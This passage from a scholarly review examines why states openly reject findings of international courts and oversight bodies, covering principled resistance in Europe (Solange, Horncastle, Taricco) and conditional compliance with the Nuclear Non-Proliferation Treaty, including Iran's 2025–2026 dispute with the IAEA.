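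The two kinds of dispute can be hard to separate. Lesch and colleagues warn that an argument about application can conceal a deeper challenge, as when US government lawyers defined torture so narrowly after 2001 that little remained of the ban. A government that openly rejects a ruling may also accept the rule but deny the review body's authority to apply it. China, for example, says it respects the law of the sea but calls the 2016 award void. Such a refusal might leave the rule intact but still show other governments how to dismiss a tribunal.

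Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz argue in *Why norms rarely die* that norms are resilient, citing the rules against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the duty to declare war formally. They conclude that governments modified or replaced these norms, or no longer needed them. Each norm can recover after a period of violations because it belongs to a larger body of rules.

Panke and Petersohn are less optimistic. They found that a norm can disappear if its challengers are stronger than its defenders, the wider setting is changing, and its wording is too precise to be reinterpreted for the new conditions. Vague norms in stable settings survived strong challenges, but with a narrower scope. This complicates the managerial advice to reduce ambiguity, since clearer wording removes excuses for non-compliance but may also make a rule less likely to survive a challenge.

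Part of this disagreement is about what it means for a norm to die. Percy and Sandholtz count a norm as dead only if it no longer exists in any form, so a rule that now permits most of what it once prohibited still counts as alive. Members could ignore a review body's rulings long before the norm met that definition.

A violation can even lead others to reaffirm a rule. *From norm violations to norm development* (Lesch 2023) traces how this happened with torture. In the 1960s and 1970s, European human rights bodies examined allegations against Greece and the United Kingdom. To decide whether the two governments had broken the ban on torture and ill-treatment, they had to define torture, and the 1984 UN Convention against Torture took up their definition. Their decisions developed the law but left some doubt about how severe the suffering had to be.

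Reaffirming a norm on paper may change little in practice, and it depends on other governments supporting the review body. Charli Carpenter, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that other states' reactions indicate a norm's strength better than public opinion in the country that broke it. By that measure, the growing number of governments calling for respect for the South China Sea award was a good sign for the tribunal, even though China's conduct had changed little.

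### Why clustering does not prove contagion

A wave of refusals that looks like contagion may come from a common cause. It may also occur because the members share a lasting trait, such as weak courts, that makes each of them likely to defy the regime whatever the others do.

In a hypothetical regime of ten members, each has a 10% chance of defying in an ordinary year. On average, one member defies, and the chance that four or more defy is about 1.3%. In a shared crisis, each member's chance rises to 40%. Four members then defy on average, and the chance that four or more defy is about 62%. An observer unaware of the crisis would see an extraordinary wave of defiance, although no member had responded to another.

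Data from many years would not remove the problem. If a crisis occurred in one year in five, a member would defy in 25% of the years in which a particular other member also defied, but in only 14% of the remaining years. A researcher could easily mistake that difference for influence. And if crises lasted several years, one member's defiance would help predict another's a year later, so a researcher could also mistake the order of events for evidence of influence.

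Similarities among members can also make unrelated refusals look as if they spread. Suppose five members with weak courts each have a 19% chance of defying in any year, while five with strong courts each have a 1% chance. The group will average one refusal a year, but 95% of refusals will come from the members with weak courts. If those members are neighbours, a map will seem to show defiance crossing borders.

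Researchers can look for evidence that would differ between the three explanations:

| Evidence | Influence | Common cause | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Members defy after learning of the first refusal | Members defy after the shared event, even if they have not heard of another refusal | The same members also defy in years without a crisis or an earlier refusal |
| Unequal exposure | Defiance is highest among members with close ties to the first defier, even if the event did not affect them | Defiance is highest among members that the event hit hardest, even if they have no ties to the first defier | Defiance is highest among members with the shared trait, whatever their ties |
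| Stated reasons | Governments cite or copy the first refusal | Governments cite the event | Governments cite long-standing problems of their own |

Unequal exposure to the first refusal is usually the most informative evidence, because it separates members that saw the refusal from members that only shared the grievance. Stated reasons are weaker evidence, because governments with the same complaint may independently use the same words, and a government that has already decided to defy the regime may cite an earlier refusal as an excuse. Private records from before the first refusal would help more, because they could show that a government had already planned its own refusal and so could not have got the idea from another member's.

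African resistance to the International Criminal Court shows how hard these explanations are to separate. The UN Security Council referred the conflict in Darfur to the court in 2005. Sudan denounced the referral, but few other African governments did. Resistance spread after the prosecutor sought a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2008 and the court began to pursue senior Kenyan politicians. The African Union asked the Security Council to suspend the al-Bashir case, but the Council merely took note of the request. In 2009, the union told its members not to cooperate with the warrant. According to Lesch and colleagues, al-Bashir then made more than 75 trips abroad.

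The timing suggests a common cause, since three years of Sudanese complaints had attracted little support before the prosecutor pursued a sitting president. Lesch and colleagues think self-interest cannot explain why governments facing no investigation also joined in, and they emphasise frustration with institutions that ignored African objections. But a leader with no case pending may still fear one later, which would be a form of similarity. Influence probably played a part too, because the governments coordinated through the African Union. A government that received al-Bashir in line with the union's decision was partly carrying out a collective choice, so counting every visit as a new case of contagion would exaggerate how far defiance had spread.

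## The view that open rejection can be legitimate dissent

Some governments and judges reject a review body's finding because they sincerely think it is wrong. If they are right, their refusal may improve the regime, since review bodies make mistakes that members often cannot easily correct. Most of the evidence comes from Europe, where national judges who disagree with an international court usually publish their reasons.

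### How a refusal could correct a mistake

The European Court of Human Rights interprets a 1950 treaty in the light of present-day conditions. Governments that think its judges have read too much into the treaty cannot easily overrule them, because an amendment needs the consent of every member. Protocol 14, which simplified the court's procedures, opened for signature in 2004 but took effect only in 2010, after Russia became the last member to ratify it. Donald (2020) notes in *Principled resistance to ECtHR Judgments* that the Norwegian philosopher Andreas Føllesdal has called principled non-compliance the "ultimate correction device" for judges' mistakes.

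A national court's refusal to follow a mistaken precedent may also bring the mistake back before the Strasbourg court. People normally complain to Strasbourg only after losing in their national courts. If national judges applied the precedent, the people it favoured would win and have nothing to complain about, and the government could not appeal to Strasbourg against its own courts. The Strasbourg judges would have few chances to reconsider it.

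### Breuer's definition of principled resistance

The legal scholar Marten Breuer, who edited *Principled Resistance to ECtHR Judgments* (2019), defines principled resistance in that volume as a legal conflict that leads to a permanent blockade. The conflict is normally between the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. In a permanent blockade, the state cannot and will not carry out the judgment. It may come from a deep disagreement with the court about how to protect human rights, from a clash between the judgment and the country's "national identity", or from both.

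Breuer (2021), in *The Concept of 'Principled Resistance' to ECtHR Judgments*, treats disagreement as permissible but principled resistance as impermissible, because Article 46 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges a state that loses a case to carry out the judgment, with no exception for constitutional objections. A judgment against one country does not formally bind the others, however, so their judges have some freedom to question its reasoning. Breuer finds that principled resistance is extremely rare.

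Nobody can be sure at the time of a refusal that it will be permanent. For decades, Austria's Constitutional Court read the right to a fair hearing more narrowly than the European Court of Human Rights did, and it hinted that basic principles of the Austrian constitution might prevent it from adopting the broader reading. Parliament eventually ended the conflict by amending the constitution.

National identity is even harder to define. In 1983, Irish voters put a strict ban on abortion into their constitution, and Ireland later obtained a protocol to shield it from European Union law. Few rules had a better claim to be part of a country's identity. Yet voters removed the ban in 2018, after the UN Human Rights Committee had found, in non-binding views, that Irish abortion law violated human rights.

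The definition is also hard to apply because it does not mention motives. According to MDX Minds (2017), a Middlesex University blog, two scholars treat Britain's resistance to votes for prisoners as a model of principled refusal, while a chapter in Breuer's own volume calls it political defiance. The definition also does not require a government that refuses a judgment to accept similar refusals from others.

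### Law-breakers and would-be law-makers

Goodin (2005), in *Toward an International Rule of Law*, makes equal treatment a requirement for legitimate dissent. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that grow out of what states generally do and accept as law. Goodin argues that because no legislature can amend these rules, a state can propose a change only by breaking the existing one. To count as a would-be law-maker and not just a law-breaker, the state must break the rule openly, accept the legal consequences, and be prepared to have the same rules applied to it as to everyone else.

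A unilateral act can become law. In 1945, President Truman claimed for the United States the resources of the continental shelf off its coasts, although no settled rule gave it that right. Other governments made similar claims, and a 1958 convention granted these rights to every coastal state. But a government that proposes a new rule for everyone cannot control how far others will take it. In 1947, Chile and Peru claimed control of the sea out to 200 nautical miles, and the United States objected.

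Goodin's criteria come from civil disobedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* (2007) calls the philosopher John Rawls's account of it the most widely accepted. Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. Protesters who accept their punishment show that they still respect the law as a whole.

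Accepting the consequences means less for a government that may face only criticism for rejecting a finding than for a protester who may go to prison. A World Trade Organization member that keeps an unlawful measure and accepts the tariffs imposed in response comes closer to Goodin's standard. China openly rejected the South China Sea award, but it calls the award void and accepts no legal consequences from it.

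*Can Political Institutions Commit Civil Disobedience?* (2020) objects more broadly that the comparison fails because states command police and armies. It argues that disobedience by officials raises different and probably greater problems than disobedience by citizens. The objection has force in oversight regimes because the member refusing a finding is often much more powerful than the body that issued it.

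Goodin's argument also fits treaties less well than custom, because treaties have amendment procedures, though slow ones. It fits a dispute between Germany and Italy better. In 2012, the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity under customary law by letting Italian courts hear compensation claims for Nazi war crimes. Italy's parliament passed a law to comply, but the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2014, holding that the victims must have access to a court. *Civil Disobedience to International Law* (2018) treats the Constitutional Court's ruling as a challenge to the assumption that obeying international law promotes human rights.

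Courts in South Korea and Brazil have since denied foreign states immunity in wartime cases of their own. The Italian judges may have helped start a change in the law, although the other courts also had domestic reasons to rule as they did. Italy has also borne some of the cost through a fund it set up in 2022 to pay victims, so that they would not need to seize German property.

### Germany's conditional acceptance of outside courts

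A court can also announce in advance when it would refuse to comply. In 1970, the European Court of Justice ruled against a German maize exporter that had forfeited a deposit, and held that the law of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, prevailed even over national constitutions. The Community's treaties listed no fundamental rights. According to the political scientist Alec Stone Sweet, quoted in *Re-Examining Solange I* (Lang, Kovács and Kumm, 2025), the European judges thought the common market would fail unless Community law was supreme, while national judges would not accept its supremacy without enforceable rights.

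Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 29 May 1974, in a decision known as *Solange I*, that it would check Community law against German fundamental rights so long as (*solange*) the Community had no comparable catalogue of rights. It found the deposit rule compatible with those rights, so the exporter still lost. Three of the eight judges dissented, warning that such checks could endanger the Community's existence.

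The European Parliament spent a year studying the decision's consequences, and in 1977 the Community's main institutions promised to respect fundamental rights. In *Solange II* (1986), the German court found that the Community's protection had become adequate and suspended its own checks for as long as it stayed adequate. The court has never used the *Solange* reservation to set aside a European law. Lang and colleagues call this a "carrot and stick" method, because the German court reduces its scrutiny as European institutions take rights more seriously.

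It is uncertain how much the threat achieved. Ulrich Everling, a former judge of the European Court of Justice, called it a myth that *Solange I* had led to better protection of rights. The court had begun to recognise fundamental rights in 1969 and expanded on them in a ruling two weeks before *Solange I*. The German decision may have sped up a change already under way.

The German court has used a separate reservation, which concerns whether European institutions have exceeded their powers. In May 2020, it refused to follow a European Court of Justice ruling upholding a European Central Bank bond-buying programme. According to *Constitutional pluralism and authoritarianism*, responses included talk of legal action against Germany and proposals for a mixed tribunal of European and national judges. The German parliament soon said it was satisfied with the European Central Bank's explanations,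 and Germany's central bank stayed in the programme.

Germany's reservation about Strasbourg judgments comes from a family dispute. Kazim Görgülü had won a case in Strasbourg over custody of and access to his son, but a court in Naumburg again denied him access. In October 2004, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the denial violated his right to family life (Lübbe-Wolff 2006, *ECtHR and national jurisdiction*). When the Naumburg court then rejected his request for custody on the ground that the Strasbourg judgment did not bind it, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for him again.

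The headnotes to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 14 October 2004* require German courts to take Strasbourg rulings into account as far as accepted methods of interpretation allow. A court can violate the constitution either by ignoring such a ruling or by rigidly enforcing it against higher-ranking law. Lübbe-Wolff reports that the phrase "take into account" caused consternation because critics had expected a word such as "obey". According to a University of Konstanz conference page, by 2017 the German constitution had not prevented the country from carrying out a Strasbourg judgment.

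### Why a right to refuse is hard to limit

Other courts could adopt Germany's reservations without its restraint. Russia's Constitutional Court cited *Görgülü* in 2015 when it claimed the power to block Strasbourg judgments. Lang and colleagues report that government-controlled courts in Poland and Hungary used German rulings to justify departures from European Union law. These courts might have defied the European judges anyway, but the German decisions gave them a respectable precedent.

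The political scientist Daniel Kelemen concludes that national courts should have no right to refuse to apply European Union law. *Constitutional pluralism and loyal opposition* (Flynn, 2021) quotes him arguing that states which choose to join the Union and remain in it must accept the unconditional supremacy of its law. This objection is difficult for sincere dissenters, because Goodin's demand for equal treatment means they must grant others any right they claim for themselves.

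Even sincere dissenters may be wrong more often than right. Suppose that a review body issues 100 findings against members and gets 95 of them right. The governments concerned refuse to accept 80% of the mistaken findings, but they also refuse 10% of the correct ones, because governments are seldom neutral about findings against them. They will refuse four mistaken findings and nine or ten correct ones, so about 70% of the refusals will be unjustified. If the body instead got 30 findings wrong, the governments would refuse 24 of those and seven correct ones, and about 77% of the refusals would be justified.

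If a refusal only leads the review body to reconsider its finding, an unjustified refusal wastes time. But if refusals block findings permanently, governments in the example stop more than two of the reliable body's correct findings for every mistaken one.

Flynn replies to Kelemen that abuse by captured courts is no reason to silence independent ones, and proposes judging each refusal to comply by the court's independence and the quality of its reasoning. Unconditional obedience would also leave national courts with no defence if European institutions went wrong. Flynn fears that the European Union may not be the bulwark against authoritarianism that many people believe it is.

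Whether open rejection is legitimate dissent depends largely on the right that the dissenter claims. *Constitutional Conflict as Judicial Civil Disobedience and Conscientious Objection* (Rom, 2026) uses two models to understand clashes between national courts and the European Court of Justice. People who engage in civil disobedience want to change a rule for everyone, whereas conscientious objectors mainly want to be excused from it. A national court that accuses the European Court of Human Rights of misreading the convention is closer to civil disobedience, and one that invokes national identity is closer to conscientious objection.

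Claims that Strasbourg has misread the Convention could spread differently from claims to an exemption for national identity. If Strasbourg corrects a misreading, every member with the same complaint loses its reason to refuse. An identity exemption leaves the rule unchanged and invites requests from other members, since every country can claim an identity. *Solange I* carried less of this risk because the German court stated what would end its objection, and the Community could provide it.

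### The dispute over hearsay evidence

The clearest case of a reasoned refusal that changed an international court's position began with two English criminal trials. A jury convicted a doctor, Imad Al-Khawaja, of indecently assaulting two patients after hearing a statement that one of them had given to the police before she died. Another jury convicted Ali Tahery of wounding a man after hearing a statement from a witness who was too frightened to testify. Neither defendant could question the absent witness.

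On 20 January 2009, a chamber of the Strasbourg court ruled that both trials had been unfair, because the untested statement was the sole or decisive evidence in each case. The British government asked for a rehearing before the court's 17-judge Grand Chamber. The panel considering the request waited for the UK Supreme Court to decide *Horncastle*, an appeal by other defendants whose convictions also rested on absent witnesses' statements. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Life in crime*, the Court of Appeal had already declined to follow the chamber's ruling.

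In the UK Supreme Court's *R v Horncastle and others* (2009), seven judges unanimously upheld the defendants' convictions. British law required the judges to take Strasbourg rulings into account, which normally meant following principles that the Strasbourg court had clearly established. But Lord Phillips, the Supreme Court's president, wrote that they could occasionally decline to follow a ruling if they doubted that Strasbourg had properly understood the British trial process. They would have to give reasons, so that the Strasbourg judges could reconsider.

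The Supreme Court argued that Parliament's safeguards already made the "sole or decisive" rule unnecessary, and that Strasbourg had adopted the rule without discussing the principle behind it, as the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* explains. It also thought the rule impractical, because trial judges would struggle to tell whether a statement was decisive, and paradoxical, because they would have to exclude evidence for being too important. Lord Phillips spent 38 paragraphs on the Strasbourg case law, the rule and the chamber's ruling, according to the paragraph references in the UKSC Blog's *Reflections on Horncastle*.

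On 15 December 2011, the Grand Chamber held that a conviction based solely or decisively on an absent witness's statement could be fair if the safeguards were strong enough. It found by 15 votes to 2 that Al-Khawaja's trial had been fair, but it unanimously found that Tahery's had not. In 2014, the Strasbourg court also found no violation in the *Horncastle* defendants' cases.

The British refusal probably influenced this outcome, since the Strasbourg judges waited for *Horncastle* and then answered its arguments at length. The new test applied to every member, rather than exempting Britain alone. It is disputable whether the test improved the law, and the two dissenting judges, András Sajó and Işıl Karakaş, thought the court was giving up an essential protection for defendants.

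*Horncastle* is weaker evidence for a right to reject final judgments, because the chamber's ruling was not yet final when the Supreme Court declined to follow it. The refusal was therefore permissible under Breuer's distinction. The Supreme Court's success may also have encouraged it to disagree again, as it did in a 2017 housing case and a 2019 case about compensation for people whose convictions had been overturned. The Grand Chamber found no violation in the compensation case in 2024.

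Italy's Constitutional Court won a similar concession from the European Court of Justice, which had ruled in the *Taricco* case in 2015 that national judges must sometimes disregard time limits on prosecuting serious tax fraud. The Italian judges thought this instruction was too vague for criminal law, and in 2017 they asked the European judges to reconsider it before they decided whether to refuse to follow it. Later that year, the European judges allowed an exception where disregarding a time limit would violate the principle that criminal law must be clear and not retroactive. Flynn considers this a model of loyal opposition. But Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, then a Strasbourg judge, accused the Italian court of inconsistency because it had defended time limits as part of Italy's constitutional identity in *Taricco* but treated them as irrelevant to the principle of clear, non-retroactive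 criminal law in a Strasbourg dispute over illegal building.

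## Whether members comply only when others do

The three views differ first on whether compliance is conditional, meaning that a member keeps a rule only if enough others do. If it is, one refusal can lead to another, but if governments comply mainly for their own reasons, most refusals should stay isolated. The best-developed test comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Kaplow's theory

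In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow starts from a bargain in which each state gives something up on the condition that the others do too. In 1962, the UN Secretary-General asked governments on what terms they would renounce nuclear weapons, and most of the 62 that replied said they would only if their neighbours did.

On this theory, each member finds compliance worthwhile only if enough others comply. This threshold is like those in Granovetter's model of riots, but it counts members that comply instead of members that defect. A country with no serious enemies may need very few others to comply, while a country with a hostile neighbour, its own uranium and skilled engineers gives up more by complying, so it may need almost all the others to comply.

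Governments don't know exactly how many others are complying. Each forms a first estimate from the design of the regime, since strict inspections make cheating less likely, and revises it as news comes in. Suppose a government will comply only if at least 90% of members do, and it expects 95% to. If new violations lower its estimate to 85%, it will stop complying, while a government with a threshold of 60% will continue. Several years without news of violations could raise the first government's estimate again and lead it to resume complying.

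Two further predictions follow. The record should matter more when inspections are strong, because a clean record is weak evidence of compliance if nobody has looked for violations. And where most members comply, the record should mainly affect the few governments already close to breaking the rules, while where most cheat, it should mainly affect the members least inclined to cheat.

Kaplow (2022) presents the same theory in *Compliance*, a chapter of a book on the "surprising success" of the nuclear regime. That success is compatible with conditional compliance, because news of compliance can lead other members to comply, just as news of violations can lead them to violate.

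### The test on nuclear weapons programmes

Kaplow used data on whether each member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a nuclear weapons programme in each year from 1968 to 2010. The data exclude the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China because the treaty recognises them as nuclear powers. Sixteen states had a programme at some point after 1968, and nine of these belonged to the treaty during at least part of their programme.

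Kaplow measured the regime's record as the number of members with a programme in a given year minus the number three years earlier. The result ranged from −3, a marked improvement, to +4. The main models also accounted for each country's wealth, access to nuclear technology, recent wars and nuclear-armed allies, and whether a rival had or wanted nuclear weapons.

Violations were more common when the compliance record was worsening. In a model covering 4,774 country-years, each additional violator in the three-year trend multiplied the odds that a member had a programme by about 1.9. That would raise a 0.1% chance of having one to about 0.2%, and a 40% chance to about 56%. The effect on most members was marginal, but in Kaplow's own example, the probability for a high-risk country rose by about 25 percentage points when the record went from slightly improving to slightly worsening.

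The record also mattered more when more members had accepted full inspections, as the theory predicts. When few had, it made no detectable difference.

A country might seek nuclear weapons because it fears a neighbour's programme, whatever it thinks of the treaty. Kaplow tried to rule this out. The result held when the models included rivals' programmes and when the compliance record counted only violations outside a country's own region. Kaplow also compared members with non-members, since fear of a neighbour should affect both groups alike. Members were about 10 points less likely than non-members to seek weapons when the record was improving, and over 25 points more likely when it was worsening. But the non-members included Israel, India and Pakistan, which had strong reasons to want the bomb whether the record was improving or worsening, so they may be a poor comparison.

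A bigger difficulty is that the record is the same for every member in a given year, so although the study has thousands of country-years, it has only 43 yearly values of the record. Anything else that changed over those years could have produced the result. In the early 1990s, for example, the Cold War ended, several countries gave up their programmes and no country began a new one. Kaplow thinks a good record leads to further success, but the end of the Cold War could have caused both the good record and the restraint.

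The count of violators also appears to include the country whose behaviour it is meant to explain. A state that starts a programme adds one to the count, which automatically creates some correlation. Counting only violators in other regions avoids this problem, and the correlation still holds in that version, which is probably the best evidence in the study.

Kaplow dates a programme from when it began, although other states often found out years later. The result held when Kaplow assumed that poorer countries, or those without a nuclear-armed ally, learned of programmes only after five years. Iraq is still hard to interpret. Some of its secret work had gone on next to buildings that inspectors visited, and if members learn from the record, the discovery in 1991 should have alarmed them. In the data, however, the end of the Iraqi programme counts as an improvement, and the 1990s became the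 only decade of the nuclear age in which no new country began a programme. South Africa disarmed in the same period, which may have outweighed the bad news from Iraq, but the test still depends heavily on guesses about what governments concluded from each event.

Most of these programmes were quiet breaches rather than open rejections. Kaplow counts a state as a violator if it sought nuclear weapons, whether or not the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found it in breach. North Korea's withdrawal in 2003 could even have improved the compliance record on this measure, since a state that leaves is no longer a member in violation. The study is therefore evidence that breaches can encourage other breaches, but it does not show whether refusing a finding has the same effect.

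### The dominoes that governments expected

Officials have predicted waves of nuclear proliferation since before the treaty existed. In March 1963, President Kennedy said the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. China tested a bomb in October 1964, and a few months later a committee led by the former defence official Roswell Gilpatric told President Johnson that the world was nearing a point of no return.

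India's nuclear test in 1974 brought new warnings. The CIA reported that confidence in the treaty was falling, and the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal wrote in 1976 that many nations were giving up hope of stopping the spread. After North Korea left the treaty, a UN panel warned in 2004 of a possible "cascade of proliferation". When North Korea tested a bomb two years later, attention turned to Japan and South Korea.

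| Test | Countries that seemed likely to follow | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | India, Japan and others | India tested in 1974. Japan studied the option in secret but ratified the treaty in 1976 |
| India, 1974 | Pakistan, and perhaps many states that had lost faith in the treaty | Pakistan, which was already working on a bomb, tested in 1998. Argentina and Brazil pursued weapons programmes and later gave them up |
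| North Korea, 2006 | Japan and South Korea | Neither has built a bomb |

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, well below Kennedy's lowest figure. This is strong evidence against the idea that any prominent test will start a general rush to acquire them, but weaker evidence against conditional compliance, because Kaplow's results suggest that only a handful of governments would be close enough to their limit to respond.

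China's bomb helped push India to build its own, and India's spurred Pakistan, which tested in May 1998, less than three weeks after India did. But India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China joined only in 1992. The clearest case of one state's bomb prompting another's was therefore among rivals outside the regime, and they seem to have acted more to protect themselves than because they had lost faith in its rules.

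The forecasts may also have failed partly because governments acted on them. After India's test, seven exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons work. If those efforts prevented a wave of proliferation, its absence does not show that members were indifferent to one another's conduct.

Japan's case, which Kaplow describes using earlier research, suggests how a government reasons when it is close to giving up restraint. Chinese tests and the negotiations over the treaty led Japan to set up secret commissions on the nuclear option. Japanese officials warned American diplomats that more tests by India or others, or a Chinese build-up, could lead Japan to seek a bomb. According to a 1974 defence memo, the United States would offer Japan firmer protection if Japan came close to having a bomb, because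 it would fear further proliferation. Japan eventually decided that it was safer under American nuclear protection. Its restraint depended on an ally's promise at least as much as on the number of other members that complied.

Two decades later, another Japanese defence study rejected nuclear weapons partly because a breakdown of the regime would hurt Japan. A government that thinks this way has a reason to keep complying after others have cheated, since leaving could cause the breakdown it wants to avoid.

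### Iran and the inspectors

Iran's dispute with the IAEA is the current test of the nuclear regime. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, which allows the agency to check Iran's nuclear material, because since 2019 Iran had not cooperated fully over undeclared material at several sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, insisted that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September 2025, the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, but Iran declared that deal over on 20 November. This chronology comes from an IAEA report published in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش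 «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 9 September, the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). It was the first referral of Iran in 20 years. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any sanctions.

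As of mid-November, the Bushehr power plant was the only Iranian nuclear facility inspectors had visited since the 2025 war. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. The UN nuclear agency says it cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

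Iran openly rejects inspections and told the agency that they could not resume until the American military threat was lifted, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). A deputy foreign minister, quoted in Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance*, complained that the attackers had disrupted inspections and then used the disruption against Iran. Iran's condition depends on how other states treat it rather than on how many of them keep the treaty's rules. Kaplow's measure of the record would not count the attacks, because bombing another country's nuclear sites does not make a state a seeker of nuclear weapons. The attacks also can't explain the earlier failures to cooperate on which the board based its June 2025 finding.

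Some Iranian politicians want to go further and leave the treaty. Members of parliament submitted an exit bill on 28 March 2026, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that the spokesman of parliament's security committee asked why the West should object when the United States had left more than 60 international organisations and conventions. He was clearly using another state's conduct as an argument, but American exits probably did not cause the bill, since its supporters complained mainly that the treaty had not protected Iran from attack.

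By October, ten exit proposals were under review, according to an article by the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian, summarised in Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*. Mousavian wants Iran to stay, arguing that rushing to build a bomb would invite attack before Iran had a working deterrent. He also points out that most states without nuclear weapons still refrain from building them, despite the regime's double standards.

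Iran's government had not decided to leave the NPT as of late November. Its top security official said in September that the decision would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). The chairman of the security committee said on 23 November that parliament would quickly pass an exit law once the leadership decided, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026).

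The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). In May 2026, that conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed text. Its president called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to both the Iran war and the recognised nuclear powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. However, the lack of an agreed text does not mean that any member broke the treaty. Observers also thought the treaty was in trouble after its 1975 and 1980 conferences, but dozens of countries joined it later.

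Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran built a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. Because Saudi Arabia is Iran's rival, it would be doing so to protect itself. A weapons programme in a distant country with no quarrel with Iran would be better evidence for Kaplow's theory.

### Currency rules, the laws of war and trade reports

Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its charter promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international transactions, and not to run several exchange rates at once. Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared countries' records over several decades and found that governments were more likely to accept these duties, and to keep them, when other countries in their region did the same.

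Simmons attributes this pattern to competition. Investors and traders can take their business to a neighbour with more reliable rules, so a government that breaks its promise loses more when its neighbours are keeping theirs. Each government's compliance then depends on its neighbours' compliance, even though nobody is retaliating or losing faith in the regime. A regional debt crisis could produce a similar pattern by pushing several governments into restrictions at once.

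In war, the other side's conduct has more immediate effects. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, James Morrow (2007) rated how well states fighting in twentieth-century wars obeyed the rules on matters such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. A state's record tended to match its enemy's, and the match was closer when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification seems to have clarified what each side could expect and what would count as a breach.

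The match was also weaker for rules that individual soldiers can break. An army can hold back its chemical weapons by central order, but it cannot supervise every soldier who takes a prisoner. A government may therefore be willing to match its enemy's restraint but unable to make its soldiers comply. Some of the correlation may come from the wars themselves, because a war for national survival can make both sides ruthless even if neither is copying the other. The laws of war also apply between two enemies, whereas most members of an oversight regime are bystanders to any given breach.

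World Trade Organization members have to submit about 170 kinds of notifications about their policies. Karlas and Parízek (2020), in *Supply of Policy Information in the World Trade Organization*, examined one-time and regular notifications from 1995 to 2014. Some members met well over 80% of their obligations, and others less than 20%. Members with larger economies, more capable administrations and more memberships in international organisations reported more.

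Karlas and Parízek tested five explanations based on governments' trade preferences and institutions, but not whether a government reports less when others report less. Members did differ widely, though, and many kept reporting even though all of them could see the same poor overall record. Either their reporting depended little on what others did or, as with the ozone reports that Chayes and Chayes discussed, the main obstacle was a shortage of staff and data. Missing reports are also a poor guide to what happens when a rule requires a government to give up something it badly wants.

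### What votes at the United Nations measure

*Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, by Dothan and two co-authors, covers far more countries and subjects. It identifies 188 UN resolutions on violations of international law between 1946 and 2023 and uses 75 of them in its main analysis. The researchers examined whether each government voted for the resolution, and compared that government with the violators on a scale combining the rule of law, political stability and democracy.

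About 62% of the votes supported the resolutions. In most versions of the basic model, a country that scored one unit higher relative to the violators was 2 to 4.5 percentage points more likely to vote in favour. A typical difference between countries (one standard deviation, or about 2.5 units) corresponds to 5 to 11 points. The study also reports effects of 14.5% to 29% from other models, but those figures look like raw coefficients rather than changes in probability.

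The researchers interpret the pattern as a bandwagon effect, in which governments follow states that resemble them. The effect was clear among democracies. Among autocracies, it did not appear in the main voting models but did appear in a second analysis, which estimated each country's general attitude to compliance. That estimate uses the same governance gap that the researchers then use to explain it, so part of the relationship comes from how the estimate was made.

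The larger problem is that a government's vote on another state's violation doesn't show whether it meets its own obligations. A government can condemn an invasion while ignoring a court ruling against itself, or abstain to protect a trade deal while complying with every treaty it has signed. Similar governments may also vote alike because they have similar interests. To show that non-compliance spreads, the study would need to track whether governments met their own obligations after another state's breach.

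The choice of cases adds some noise. In years with several violators, the study compares voters with the violators' average, so its explanation of a 2021 vote on Myanmar depends partly on how closely the voter resembles Russia. The study's list of resolutions includes some from the Security Council, where only the council's members vote. It also names Serbia as the violator in a 2008 resolution asking the International Court of Justice about Kosovo's independence, although Serbia had requested that resolution and a vote in favour supported its proposal.

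### Whether harm to other members makes the difference

Kaplow expects compliance to be conditional in regimes where one member's breach makes compliance less valuable for the rest. Arms control and trade fit this description, but most human rights rules do not. Simmons made the same point in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*.

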